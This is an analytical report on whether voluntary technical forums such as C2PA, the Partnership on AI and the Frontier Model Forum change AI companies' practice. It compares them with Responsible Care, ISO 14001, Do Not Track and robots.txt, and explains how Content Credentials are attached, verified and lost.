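# Do non-binding multistakeholder technical forums change AI industry practice?

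## What are these forums, and what would show that one changed practice?

A non-binding technical forum is a standing body in which separate organisations agree on specifications, guidance or commitments, with no legal penalty for participants that ignore them. Several of these forums now work on artificial intelligence. Many are multistakeholder, meaning they admit more than one kind of participant, such as companies, civil-society groups, academics and governments. Their documents range from specifications precise enough for engineers to implement and testers to check, to statements of principle that a company can endorse without changing any of its products.

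Governments have relied on voluntary agreements for much of their AI policy. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) list examples in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, including the commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023, a G7 code of conduct and company pledges at the 2024 Seoul summit. They also warn that a public promise can create an illusion of significant action while the company changes nothing. The measure of change should therefore be deployed practice, meaning what a company's released products and working procedures do, rather than what the company has signed or announced.

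### Four kinds of forum

In a specification consortium, organisations that need a common technical format write it together. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is the main example in AI. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the image-verification company Truepic founded it in February 2021, according to C2PA's *News* page. It writes the specification for Content Credentials, signed metadata attached to a media file that records how the file was created and later edited.

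Any organisation may apply to join C2PA, which operates legally under the Joint Development Foundation, but the steering committee must approve the application. An earlier version of the membership agreement set annual fees of $27,000 for steering members and $5,000 for general members, and charged contributors nothing. C2PA's *Membership* list has hundreds of contributors and eleven steering members: Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Publicis, Sony, TikTok and Truepic. If the steering committee can't reach consensus, a decision needs three quarters of the steering members who attended at least half of the last four meetings, with one vote for each organisation. General members, such as the human-rights group WITNESS, can vote in the working groups that draft the specification, but only the steering committee gives final approval.

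A mixed-membership partnership gives civil society a larger formal role and usually produces guidance instead of specifications. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016. Its more than one hundred partners now include Apple, OpenAI, the American Civil Liberties Union and UNICEF. According to its *Transparency and Governance* page, companies and other organisations may apply at any time, the board must approve each application, and the bylaws require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and non-profit organisations. The directors approve the overall research strategy but do not decide the content of individual projects. Partners contribute to the guidance, but the organisation makes the final decisions. Corporate members make charitable contributions that they cannot earmark for particular work. According to its *PAI annual report 2025*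 (2026), companies supplied 53% of revenue and philanthropy 47%. The partnership's publications include a 2023 framework for synthetic media and guidance on releasing large AI models safely.

The Frontier Model Forum admits only companies, so it is not multistakeholder, but it belongs in the comparison because its members build many of the most capable AI models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Member firms fund it through fees and have representatives on its operating board, according to its *Our mission* page. It publishes technical reports and issue briefs on severe risks such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, and runs a channel for confidential warnings. In March 2025, the members agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats against them and dangerous capabilities, according to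 the forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page.

Formal standards bodies are older and more procedural. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has one member per country, 173 in all, and does not admit companies or individuals. Only full members vote. National bodies nominate experts to the working groups, but the experts act in their own right, not as delegates. An engineer from an AI company can therefore help draft a standard, though the company has no vote on it. Under ISO's rules, a draft passes if two thirds of the committee's participating members favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. The second condition gives weight to countries that took no part in the drafting. National subscriptions and sales of standards pay for the central secretariat, while ISO acknowledges that experts often cover their own expenses. ISO develops its AI standards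 jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

CEN and CENELEC do similar work for Europe and have 43 national members in 34 countries, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European Standardization*. Their members cast weighted votes. After approval, each member must adopt the text as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard, under the procedure in CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards*. This requirement binds the standards bodies, but companies remain free to ignore the standard. The European Commission can also request a harmonised standard, written to support an EU law. For such requests, CEN counts the votes twice under its *Voting policy*, once across all members and once among a designated class of them. If the results still differ after discussion, the designated class prevails. Consumer groups and other societal organisations may submit an opinion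 at the final vote, according to CENELEC's *Formal Vote* rules, but they cannot vote.

The charge of capture, meaning that the firms a forum's rules ought to constrain control how those rules are made, rests on differences in who pays and who votes. The Frontier Model Forum's board consists of the firms whose conduct its guidance covers. C2PA's steering committee consists mostly of companies that would have to build the specification into their own products. Proving capture would also take evidence that the firms' control made the rules weaker, since a media specification that Adobe, Google and Meta had no part in might never reach their products. Money can also shape a process without any formal control. Where experts cover their own expenses, as at ISO, large employers can more easily keep someone involved for the years that a standard takes.

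A separate problem is fragmentation, where several incompatible or overlapping specifications exist for the same task. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) gives an example from watermarking, which places a machine-detectable signal in the image. Meta reported using an invisible watermark but did not share the model that detects it, while Stability AI used an open-source method with a public decoder. A website therefore cannot rely on one detector to recognise both companies' images. CEN and CENELEC limit fragmentation among national standards by requiring their members to suspend national work on a topic once European work begins, but a consortium such as C2PA cannot order a competitor to stop its work.

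### From document to effect

A forum's document has to pass through several stages before it makes a difference to anyone outside the forum:

1. The forum publishes a specification, a guideline or a set of commitments.
2. Companies join the forum or sign the commitments.
3. Some companies implement the document in some of their products.
4. Companies make the implementation the default, so that it works for people who never open the settings menu.
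5. Users or the public benefit in a way that someone can measure. For instance, fewer people mistake a synthetic image for a photograph.

Success at one stage is weak evidence of success at the next, because each stage requires more of a company than the one before. Joining C2PA as a contributor is free, and under its membership agreement no member has to announce or market a product based on the specification.

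C2PA's own figures for adoption differ widely. In February 2026 C2PA (2026) announced that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials. The Content Authenticity Initiative, a sister organisation that promotes the technology, gives the same figure for its own membership in *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, so the announcement probably counted organisations that had joined, whether or not each had a working product. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) reports that by 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed its conformance testing, in which assessors check a product against the specification. That figure undercounts implementations, because the programme opened only in June 2025, it has a queue, and a company may sell an untested product on its own assurance that the product follows the specification. The number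 of working implementations lies between the two figures, and neither figure measures how many products attach credentials by default. Even when a product does, a screenshot, or an export through software that drops metadata, can remove the credentials before anyone sees them.

The same gap appears in the review by Wang and colleagues, who scored 16 companies against their White House commitments. All 16 earned the point for belonging to a forum or mechanism for sharing safety information, because all had joined a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Only seven earned the point for a forum that demonstrably shared information about risks, and only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with government.

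Companies with nothing to implement can also score highly. The average score on marking and tracing synthetic media was 92.2%, higher than on any other commitment, partly because companies with no image or audio models satisfied it automatically. Wang and colleagues found an average of 83.9% among the eight companies that had such models.

### The problem of causation

Even if a company's products follow a forum's recommendations after the company joins, the forum may have had no influence on them.

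The company may have acted the same way without the forum. All 16 companies in the White House review published reports on what their models could do, and the reviewers attributed this to market forces, because companies that sell models want buyers to know what the models can do. A specification can also describe what its authors already do, in which case they comply fully on the day it is published without having changed their practice.

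A second possibility is a selection effect, a difference between members and non-members that existed before the members joined. The White House review contains a clear case, in which the six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the six highest places, with an average score of 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. The criteria the Forum published in 2024 on its *Membership* page required applicants to have disclosed guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks of their models. They also had to show that they ran safety reviews capable of delaying a release and supported outside safety research. Firms that met those conditions would have scored well in a review of public safety documents even without taking part in the Forum, so the gap in scores is not strong evidence that the Forum changed their practice.

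Other details of the review point the same way but are not conclusive. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence before scoring closed, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. But six of the seven early signatories are the Forum's six members, so the two comparisons largely overlap. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%. Amazon and Meta, which joined the Forum ten months after its founding, had the lowest scores of the six members at 66.7% each. That could be because they had spent less time in the Forum, or because the keenest companies founded it. Membership also raised the scores directly, since the point for sharing information about risks went largely to Forum members, but one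 point out of 30 is worth only 3.3 percentage points of a gap of nearly 34.

The third rival explanation is a coming law. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act's duty to mark synthetic content took effect in August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A company that added marking in 2025 may have been following C2PA or preparing for the Act, and the date alone doesn't show which. Companies facing the same future law also acted differently. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) notes that Google deployed a text watermark in 2024, two years before the duty applied, while OpenAI built one and withheld it.

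### Ranking the evidence

The five kinds of available evidence, from weakest to strongest, are self-report, document review, independent product tests, before-and-after comparison, and comparison with non-members.

Self-reports are the easiest evidence to collect and the easiest for a company to slant in its own favour. Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership* counts 16 organisations that reported on their own adoption of its synthetic-media framework. Such accounts can explain how a company made a decision, which outsiders could hardly learn otherwise, but the company chooses what to tell. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes a harsher criticism of leading AI laboratories' safety pledges, arguing that the laboratories define what safety means, judge whether they have met their own standard and interpret the results.

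Document review means scoring what companies publish against an outsider's criteria. Wang and colleagues broke the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and two of them independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors. The method makes companies comparable, but it treats undisclosed practices as failures. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights (the files that contain a trained model), and some of them may have good security that they prefer not to describe. A company can also earn a point for a well-written policy even if its staff don't follow it.

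An independent product test avoids both errors because the tester examines what the product does. Rijsbosch and colleagues studied 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% of them and visible labelling of deepfakes in 8%. Both figures are much lower than the 83.9% in the White House review. The studies used different samples and criteria, but the contrast shows how much results can depend on whether researchers examine a few leading companies' documents or the wider market's products. C2PA's conformance testing is slightly weaker evidence than an outside test, because the body that runs the programme also wants the specification to spread. It also shows only that a product can produce valid credentials, not how customers have configured it.

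A single product test measures practice at one point in time, so it has to be repeated to show change. The 2025 figures for image generators are useful largely because they provide a baseline from before the EU duty applied. But a before-and-after comparison cannot separate a forum's influence from that of a law, a market trend or a scandal in the same period. Comparing members with non-members helps, since all companies in a market face the same law and much the same news. On its own, though, that comparison can mislead, because companies that join a forum may already differ from those that don't.

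The most persuasive design combines the two. Imagine that 40% of members' products and 20% of non-members' products marked their images before a specification appeared, and that two years later the shares were 70% and 45%. Members now lead by 25 percentage points, and their own share has risen by 30. Non-members' share rose by 25 over the same period, however, so the forum is left with at most a modest effect to explain:

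(70 − 40) − (45 − 20) = 5 percentage points.

Statisticians call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the forum. It can understate a forum's influence because non-members can also implement a public specification, which raises the comparison group's figure.

The ranking holds only if the underlying measurements are equally good. A comparison of members with non-members that relies on company documents, as in the White House review, has all the weaknesses of those documents.

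### How a voluntary document becomes binding

A document that is voluntary when a forum publishes it can later gain force from outside the forum, most directly through legislation. The EU AI Act relies on technical standards and codes of practice to turn its general requirements into concrete obligations, and industry takes a substantial part in writing both, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). A harmonised standard stays formally voluntary, but once it has been officially cited, authorities presume that a firm following it meets the matching legal requirement (the "presumption of conformity"). Trade law also encourages governments to adopt international standards, because the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives these standards a special status, as ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Purpose of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* points out.

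Private contracts can have the same result on a smaller scale. If a news agency requires its photo suppliers to deliver files with valid Content Credentials, a supplier that fails to do so is in breach, whatever the specification's status in public law. C2PA's membership agreement is also a contract, but it binds members on patent licensing and does not require them to use the specification. It makes the specification easier for others to use by requiring members who join a working group to license the patents that an implementer needs, except any they exclude by notice. Commitments already in force continue after a member leaves.

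Procurement works through purchasing power. C2PA wrote its deployment guidance for businesses, governments and other organisations that want to adopt the specification, and presents passing its conformance programme as a way to reduce a purchaser's risk. For untested products, C2PA suggests asking the vendor for a short demonstration that includes which default settings apply the credentials without relying on individual users. If a large public buyer made such a demonstration a condition of sale, vendors would have a commercial reason to move from the third stage to the fourth without new legislation.

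## When have companies followed voluntary standards without enforcement?

Companies follow some voluntary standards even though no law or contract requires it, because they would lose business if their products didn't work with everyone else's. Other standards are costly for a company to follow, and most of the benefit goes to competitors or the public. A model with two firms shows why this difference affects compliance.

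### Compatibility and safety

Suppose two firms each choose between two file formats. Each earns 3 if both choose the same format, because their customers can exchange files, and 0 if the formats differ. Once both use format A, a firm that switches to format B alone earns 0, so the agreement holds without enforcement. The Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting AI models to outside tools, benefits from the same incentive. However, the two firms would stay with A even if B were somewhat better, since neither gains by switching alone.

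Now suppose the standard is a safety measure. Each adoption costs the adopter 2 and gives both firms a benefit of 1.5, perhaps because fewer accidents improve the whole industry's reputation.

| | Firm B adopts | Firm B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A adopts** | A earns 1, B earns 1 | A earns −0.5, B earns 1.5 |
| **Firm A does not adopt** | A earns 1.5, B earns −0.5 | A earns 0, B earns 0 |

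If both adopt, each receives 1.5 twice and pays 2, for a net gain of 1. If only B adopts, A earns 1.5. If neither adopts, A earns 0, and if only A adopts, it loses 0.5. A therefore does better by 0.5 if it stays out, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both stay out and earn 0, although each would earn 1 if both adopted.

A penalty reverses the result if the firm expects it to cost more than the 0.5 that it gains by not adopting. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught:

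chance of detection × fine > 0.5

If inspectors catch 10% of breaches, the fine must exceed 5, which is two and a half times the cost of complying. If they catch 50%, a fine above 1 is enough, so better detection can substitute for larger fines.

The calculation assumes the firms decide only once whether to adopt. If they decide every year, each can threaten to stop adopting as soon as the other does. A firm that cheats then earns 1.5 once and nothing afterwards, while a firm that keeps adopting earns 1 a year and is ahead by the second year. The threat works only if each firm can see whether the other is following the standard, which is hard when the standard concerns internal procedures.

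Poor visibility causes two further problems, which Lenox (2004) discusses alongside free riding in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. Firms with poor records may join a programme to hide them (adverse selection), and members may skip the costly work because nobody can check (moral hazard).

A single specification can involve both kinds of incentive. Developers whose software reads Content Credentials benefit from a common format. But a company that attaches them to every image by default pays for the engineering, while much of the benefit goes to people who view the image elsewhere.

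### What can take the place of a fine

In the model, anything that makes adoption worth an extra 0.5 to the adopter alone has the same effect as the fine. Customers can provide this incentive by refusing to buy from firms that don't comply, but a request imposes no penalty if they keep buying from firms that ignore it. Ford required its suppliers to get certified to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, as Potoski and Prakash report in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005). Yet by July 2003 only 25% of automotive suppliers in North America had adopted the standard, despite requests from their biggest customers.

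Reputation motivates companies most when outsiders can tell them apart. Favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s, and polls showed that most people, except those living near a plant, did not distinguish between individual companies. A company that spent money on cleaner production therefore shared the credit with competitors that had spent nothing. A certificate can reserve that credit for its holders. Potoski and Prakash call this a club benefit and argue that it can persuade firms to take costly steps they would not take alone.

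Liability is a less reliable incentive. A firm accused of causing damage can point to its membership of a programme as evidence that it followed accepted practice. According to Nemati (2019), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would reduce the penalty for a violation if the facility had an active environmental management system, such as one certified to ISO 14001. Such protection rewards a firm for joining and could reduce its incentive to prevent harm. Outside audits can also discourage firms from joining, because they may uncover violations that regulators then punish. About 25 US states protected companies that promptly disclosed and corrected such violations, but Potoski and Prakash found no significant effect on whether facilities sought certification.

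Industries often write codes because they face the threat of regulation. Jennifer Nash observes that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that citizens and government distrust or consider inherently unsafe. The threat can also push companies to follow a code after they adopt it. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators set up, twice gave the government's nuclear regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. It also had few members, and government regulation limited competition among them, so the regulator's backing may not explain all of its success.

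### Responsible Care: a code without penalties

Self-regulation in the American chemical industry has been tested and is unusually well documented. In October 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

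The codes prescribed procedures but not results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper or by redesigning a production line. Members assessed their own progress once a year, and the programme did not require outside verification. The association's policy was to revoke the membership of companies that persistently disregarded the programme, but it had expelled none for this reason when King and Lenox (2000) published *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

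King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. They could compare members of the programme with non-members because US law required all facilities above a certain size to report their toxic emissions to the EPA. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Member companies were larger and better known than non-members, and they polluted more than the norm for their industries. In the main analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members.

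The study found no sign that Responsible Care helped its members improve faster, but it does not prove that the program made them worse. When King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, the negative effect was no longer statistically significant. However, that analysis relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it had little power to detect an effect in either direction. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

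In the study, members improved no faster after 1990 than they had before, while non-members began improving faster. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading, because the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period and the association could have presented its members' share of that fall as a success. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more, perhaps by drawing public attention to the companies that had stayed out.

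Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more directly with the fact that companies choose whether to join. They studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, and looked for influences on a company's decision that should not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. Their earlier working paper gives the example of Dow Chemical. Political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join the programme, which would also bring in its Louisiana plant. That pressure would not directly change how much the Louisiana plant pollutes.

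On this basis they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across the sample, so the estimated increase would cancel more than three years of that decline. The method fails if a company that develops a cleaner process in New Jersey also introduces it in Louisiana, because the pressure in New Jersey would then affect both plants. Even so, two studies with different methods did not find the reduction in pollution that the programme promised.

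The record on accidents is better. Among 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership reduced accidents by an estimated 0.66 to 2.99 per 100 plants a year, depending on the statistical method. One plausible explanation is that companies had more to gain from following the accident codes, because an explosion destroys their own equipment and stops production, whereas the harm from routine emissions falls mostly on other people.

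For critics, outside inspectors were a natural remedy for Responsible Care's weak results on pollution. King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance. Responsible Care made outside certification mandatory from 2005, which allowed researchers to test the remedy.

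Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the introduction of third-party certification. Using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, they found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. The accident finding is weaker evidence of failure, because accidents are rare and a modest improvement would be hard to detect. Certification may have added little because the underlying codes concerned procedures, and an auditor can confirm that a plant has a programme for reducing waste without establishing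 that it produces less waste.

The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still runs Responsible Care. *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits and that hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. These figures cover only members, so they do not show how much of the fall is due to the programme.

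### ISO 14001: better results, with the law in the background

Like Responsible Care, ISO 14001 prescribes management procedures instead of levels of pollution. A facility must review its environmental practices, write a plan, assign responsibilities and correct the problems it finds. It may declare its own conformity, but ISO strongly encourages outside audits and certification. When Potoski and Prakash studied the standard, setting up the system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

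Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, 151 of which had obtained certification by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as out of compliance with air pollution rules. After adjusting for each facility's earlier record, its inspections and the factors that affected whether it became certified, they estimated that certification reduced time out of compliance by about 25 days a year.

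The unadjusted gap was much smaller. Certified facilities spent 11.4% of the time out of compliance and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. Most of the estimated effect therefore depends on the adjustment for which facilities chose to join. Some adjustment makes sense, because facilities with mixed compliance records were more likely to seek certification than those that were always or never in compliance. But the model is based on the assumption that a facility's emissions can influence whether it seeks certification but don't otherwise affect its compliance. The result held in several alternative models, though the published standard error is consistent with an effect anywhere from about 4 to 52 days.

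Potoski and Prakash suggest that ISO 14001 did better than Responsible Care had in King and Lenox's study because of its outside audits. Regulators and plant managers told them that audits discouraged companies from neglecting the standard after certification. But the researchers present this as a conjecture, and they did not compare audited facilities with unaudited ones that had adopted the same system. Later evidence on Responsible Care, where mandatory certification had no discernible effect, suggests that audits are not sufficient.

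The surrounding law may matter more. Certification in this study helped companies obey rules that already carried penalties, and facilities that the government inspected more often were more likely to seek certification. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that the standard would work if those rules were weaker. The study is therefore good evidence that voluntary standards can support enforcement, but only weak evidence that they can replace it.

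In a companion paper, *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied pollution itself rather than compliance with the law. They analysed more than 3,000 facilities and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than the others did. Later research has been mixed. *Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025) reviews 16 studies that used quantitative measures of environmental performance. Eight favoured ISO 14001, six found no significant difference and two had mixed results. Four of the six null results came from simple comparisons that did not control for other differences between firms, but the six also include a study of 7,899 American facilities.

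The same paper also analyses 512 multinational companies from 2013 to 2022. Its estimates imply that moving from no certified facilities to full certification would lower a company's energy use per unit of output by about 16% in the same year, and its greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy by about 13%. Companies with more certified facilities also used more renewable energy, but their remaining non-renewable energy was not significantly cleaner. These effects are large for a management standard, but the sample includes only companies that disclosed enough data to be in a commercial database. The analysis also relies on companies' past behaviour to separate the effect of certification from the effect of already being well managed.

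National figures are even harder to interpret. EVS's *ISO 14001 and greenhouse gas emissions* (2026) reports preliminary research by the Standards Council of Canada in which a 1% increase in certifications was associated with a 0.14% reduction in emissions per unit of GDP. Countries where more factories are certified may also be adopting cleaner technology and stricter laws, and a standards council has an interest in showing that standards work.

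### Why the auditor's paymaster matters

An outside audit is useful only if the auditor has a reason to report accurately. In many industries, and in ISO 14001 certification, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose the contract after an unfavourable report. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether this arrangement distorts audit results.

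They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law already required certain plants to submit an annual audit. Both auditors and plants said that a company could buy a report for about $200 to $300, less than it would cost to take the measurements properly. The experiment included 473 plants. Half kept the existing system, while the researchers changed four things for the rest:

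- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent technicians to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to their accuracy.

Under the existing system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The reforms reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. Plants then cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

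Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. It also took place under a mandatory system in which the regulator could fine or close a plant, so the fall in pollution required both honest information and a credible penalty. The improvement in reporting is more transferable. Auditors who worked in both groups at the same time reported more accurately for the plants where they were paid independently and might be checked.

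### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Do Not Track was a web standard that let users ask websites and their advertising partners not to track them. When a user turned on a browser setting, the browser attached a short message to each request for a web page. The recipients decided whether to honour the message.

Browser makers had little trouble adding the Do Not Track signal. Microsoft added it to Internet Explorer in March 2011, Apple followed in Safari a month later, and Google added it to Chrome in November 2012. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web, formed a working group in 2011 to define the signal and what complying with it meant. By 2018 all the major browsers had implemented the signal, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018).

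Websites and advertisers had much more to lose, since tracking helped them sell advertising. In 2013 the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry group, withdrew from the working group, and the working group's co-chair, Peter Swire, left around the same time. Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* reports that W3C's chief executive promised to continue "with renewed momentum", while Swire was among those who doubted that the effort would succeed. The specification became a candidate for formal adoption in August 2015 but never went further.

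W3C closed the *Tracking Protection Working Group* on 17 January 2019, according to the group's page. The final version of *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* attributes the decision to insufficient deployment and a lack of planned support. In their first draft of an explanation, the group's members wrote that too few W3C members had been willing to implement the standard. Wendy Seltzer of W3C suggested that too few sites had been willing. Her version fits the history better, because browsers had implemented their side years earlier. Counting the products that supported Do Not Track would have suggested that the standard had succeeded, even though the websites receiving the signal largely ignored it.

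The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, did not save the Do Not Track standard. The working group spent its last phase trying to show that the signal could handle consent under the regulation. But the regulation did not specifically require websites to honour Do Not Track, so a site could meet its duties through its own consent banner and continue to ignore the signal.

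Global Privacy Control, which a group of publishers, browser makers and privacy organisations launched in 2020, uses almost the same mechanism to request only that a site not sell or share the user's personal data. California's privacy rules require the businesses they cover to treat such a signal as a valid legal objection. In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state's attorney general alleged, among other things, that it had failed to process these signals. In October 2025 California passed a law requiring browsers to offer an opt-out signal from January 2027.

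The comparison is informative because the two signals are technically similar, though the newer one's narrower request may also have made it easier to accept. A settlement shows that companies can now face legal consequences for ignoring the signal, but not how many websites comply. The same question about compliance arises for the AI labelling laws that took effect in 2026.

### Robots.txt and AI crawlers

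Robots.txt is a plain text file in which a website lists the pages that automated programs called crawlers should not visit. The software engineer Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994, and it remained an informal convention until 2022, when the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal specification. The specification states that the rules are not a form of access authorisation, so a crawler that ignores them meets no technical barrier.

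The convention suited search engines because they had a continuing relationship with websites. Sites wanted visitors, search engines wanted pages to index, and a site could block a crawler that misbehaved. A company that collects text to train an AI model may send few visitors back and may need a page only once, so it has less to lose if the site's owner objects.

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues changed the robots.txt instructions on their institution's websites and measured whether crawlers complied. Over 40 days they observed 130 self-identified crawlers and many anonymous ones. Crawlers were less likely to comply with stricter instructions, and some types, including those that gather pages for AI search, rarely checked the file. The exact rates may not apply to other institutions' sites, but the pattern is consistent with the two-firm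 model, which predicts that compliance falls as it becomes more burdensome.

Robots.txt also has a limited vocabulary. A site owner can use it to tell a named crawler to stay away from a page, but not to let the crawler index the page for search while forbidding the use of that page to train a model. In early 2025 the IETF set up its AI Preferences working group to define terms for such distinctions and a way to attach them to web content. The group missed its original target of August 2025, and its members were still debating the vocabulary at the end of the year.

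With a finished vocabulary, a crawler's operator could no longer excuse non-compliance by claiming that a site's wishes were unclear, but it would still need some other incentive to comply. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, provides part of that incentive because it commits signatories to follow robots.txt when they crawl the web.

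## Has the content-provenance coalition got AI media marked and labelled?

C2PA's record is easier to check than most forums', because anyone can generate an image, look for a credential, upload the file and see whether a label appears. Researchers and journalists published four tests of parts of this process between March 2025 and March 2026. By the end of that period, more AI tools were attaching Content Credentials, but the large social platforms still failed to label much of the AI content they received.

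### How Content Credentials work

Suppose someone asks an AI tool for a picture of a flooded street. If the tool supports Content Credentials, it creates a record called a manifest and embeds it in the image file. C2PA (2025) divides the manifest into three parts:

- Assertions are statements about the file. The specification defines 20 standard kinds, and companies can add their own. Every manifest must include a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a "hard binding", which is usually a hash. A hash is a short string that software calculates from the file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file.
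- The claim connects the assertions to the signer, the party that vouches for them.
- The signature seals the claim. The signer produces it with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature, but nobody can forge it without the key.

For AI content, the most important statement is a field called digitalSourceType. According to C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026), this field shows whether a model generated the whole file, AI enhanced it, a device captured it or a person edited it. The tool can also record the prompt and identify which part of an image AI changed.

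A signature shows only that the signer held a particular key, so a certification authority issues a certificate linking that key to a product. Web browsers use certificates in a similar way to confirm that a website is genuine. C2PA publishes a trust list of approved authorities, because a certificate means little if anyone can issue one. An early version of the specification let people issue certificates to themselves and still count as trusted sources, according to NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), a guide by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in Australia, Canada and Britain. C2PA has since corrected the problem. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, the core specification does not attribute content to individuals, in order to protect privacy, so a credential typically names the tool and not the person who used it.

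If the user crops the picture, the file no longer matches the original hash. An editing program that supports Content Credentials therefore checks the original manifest, records the result and signs a new manifest with a new hash. The new manifest lists the original picture as an "ingredient", so repeated editing builds a chain of manifests that leads back to the first. A collage can have several ingredients, each with its own history. If one program ignores credentials, the chain has a gap, but a later program can sign a new manifest, and viewers can decide whether to rely on that signer.

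To check the file, a viewer's software recalculates the hash, tests the signature and looks for the certification authority on the trust list. C2PA describes three possible results:

- "Valid" means that nobody has altered the file or its credential since signing, but the signer may not be on the trust list.
- "Trusted" means that the credential is intact and the signer is on the list.
- "No Content Credentials found" means that the tool never attached a credential or that something removed it.

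Even a trusted result doesn't show that a picture is truthful. A camera can sign an unaltered photograph of a staged scene, and the credential will accurately record that a camera took it.

A missing credential is harder to interpret. C2PA advises people to treat files without one cautiously, while the NSA and its partners warn that missing provenance information should not automatically make media less trustworthy, since a creator may withhold it for privacy or because of technical limits. The agencies' advice is more useful as long as most files have no credentials, because a warning that applies to nearly every picture doesn't help people tell them apart.

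### Where credentials get lost

Social platforms routinely make new copies of uploaded files. They change the size or quality to suit different screens, and they discard metadata to save bandwidth and protect users' privacy. The new copy no longer matches the hash and usually has no manifest. A platform could prevent the loss by signing a new manifest for its copy, as an editing program does. It could also read the credential before discarding it and label the post, but viewers would then see only what the platform chose to tell them and could not inspect the original record.

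C2PA has designed a way to recover lost credentials. The company that signs a file stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository and hides an identifier in the image as a watermark. Software that detects the watermark can retrieve the manifest. If there is no watermark, the software can calculate a fingerprint from the image's appearance and search for a match. C2PA recommends that a person review fingerprint matches, because they are approximate.

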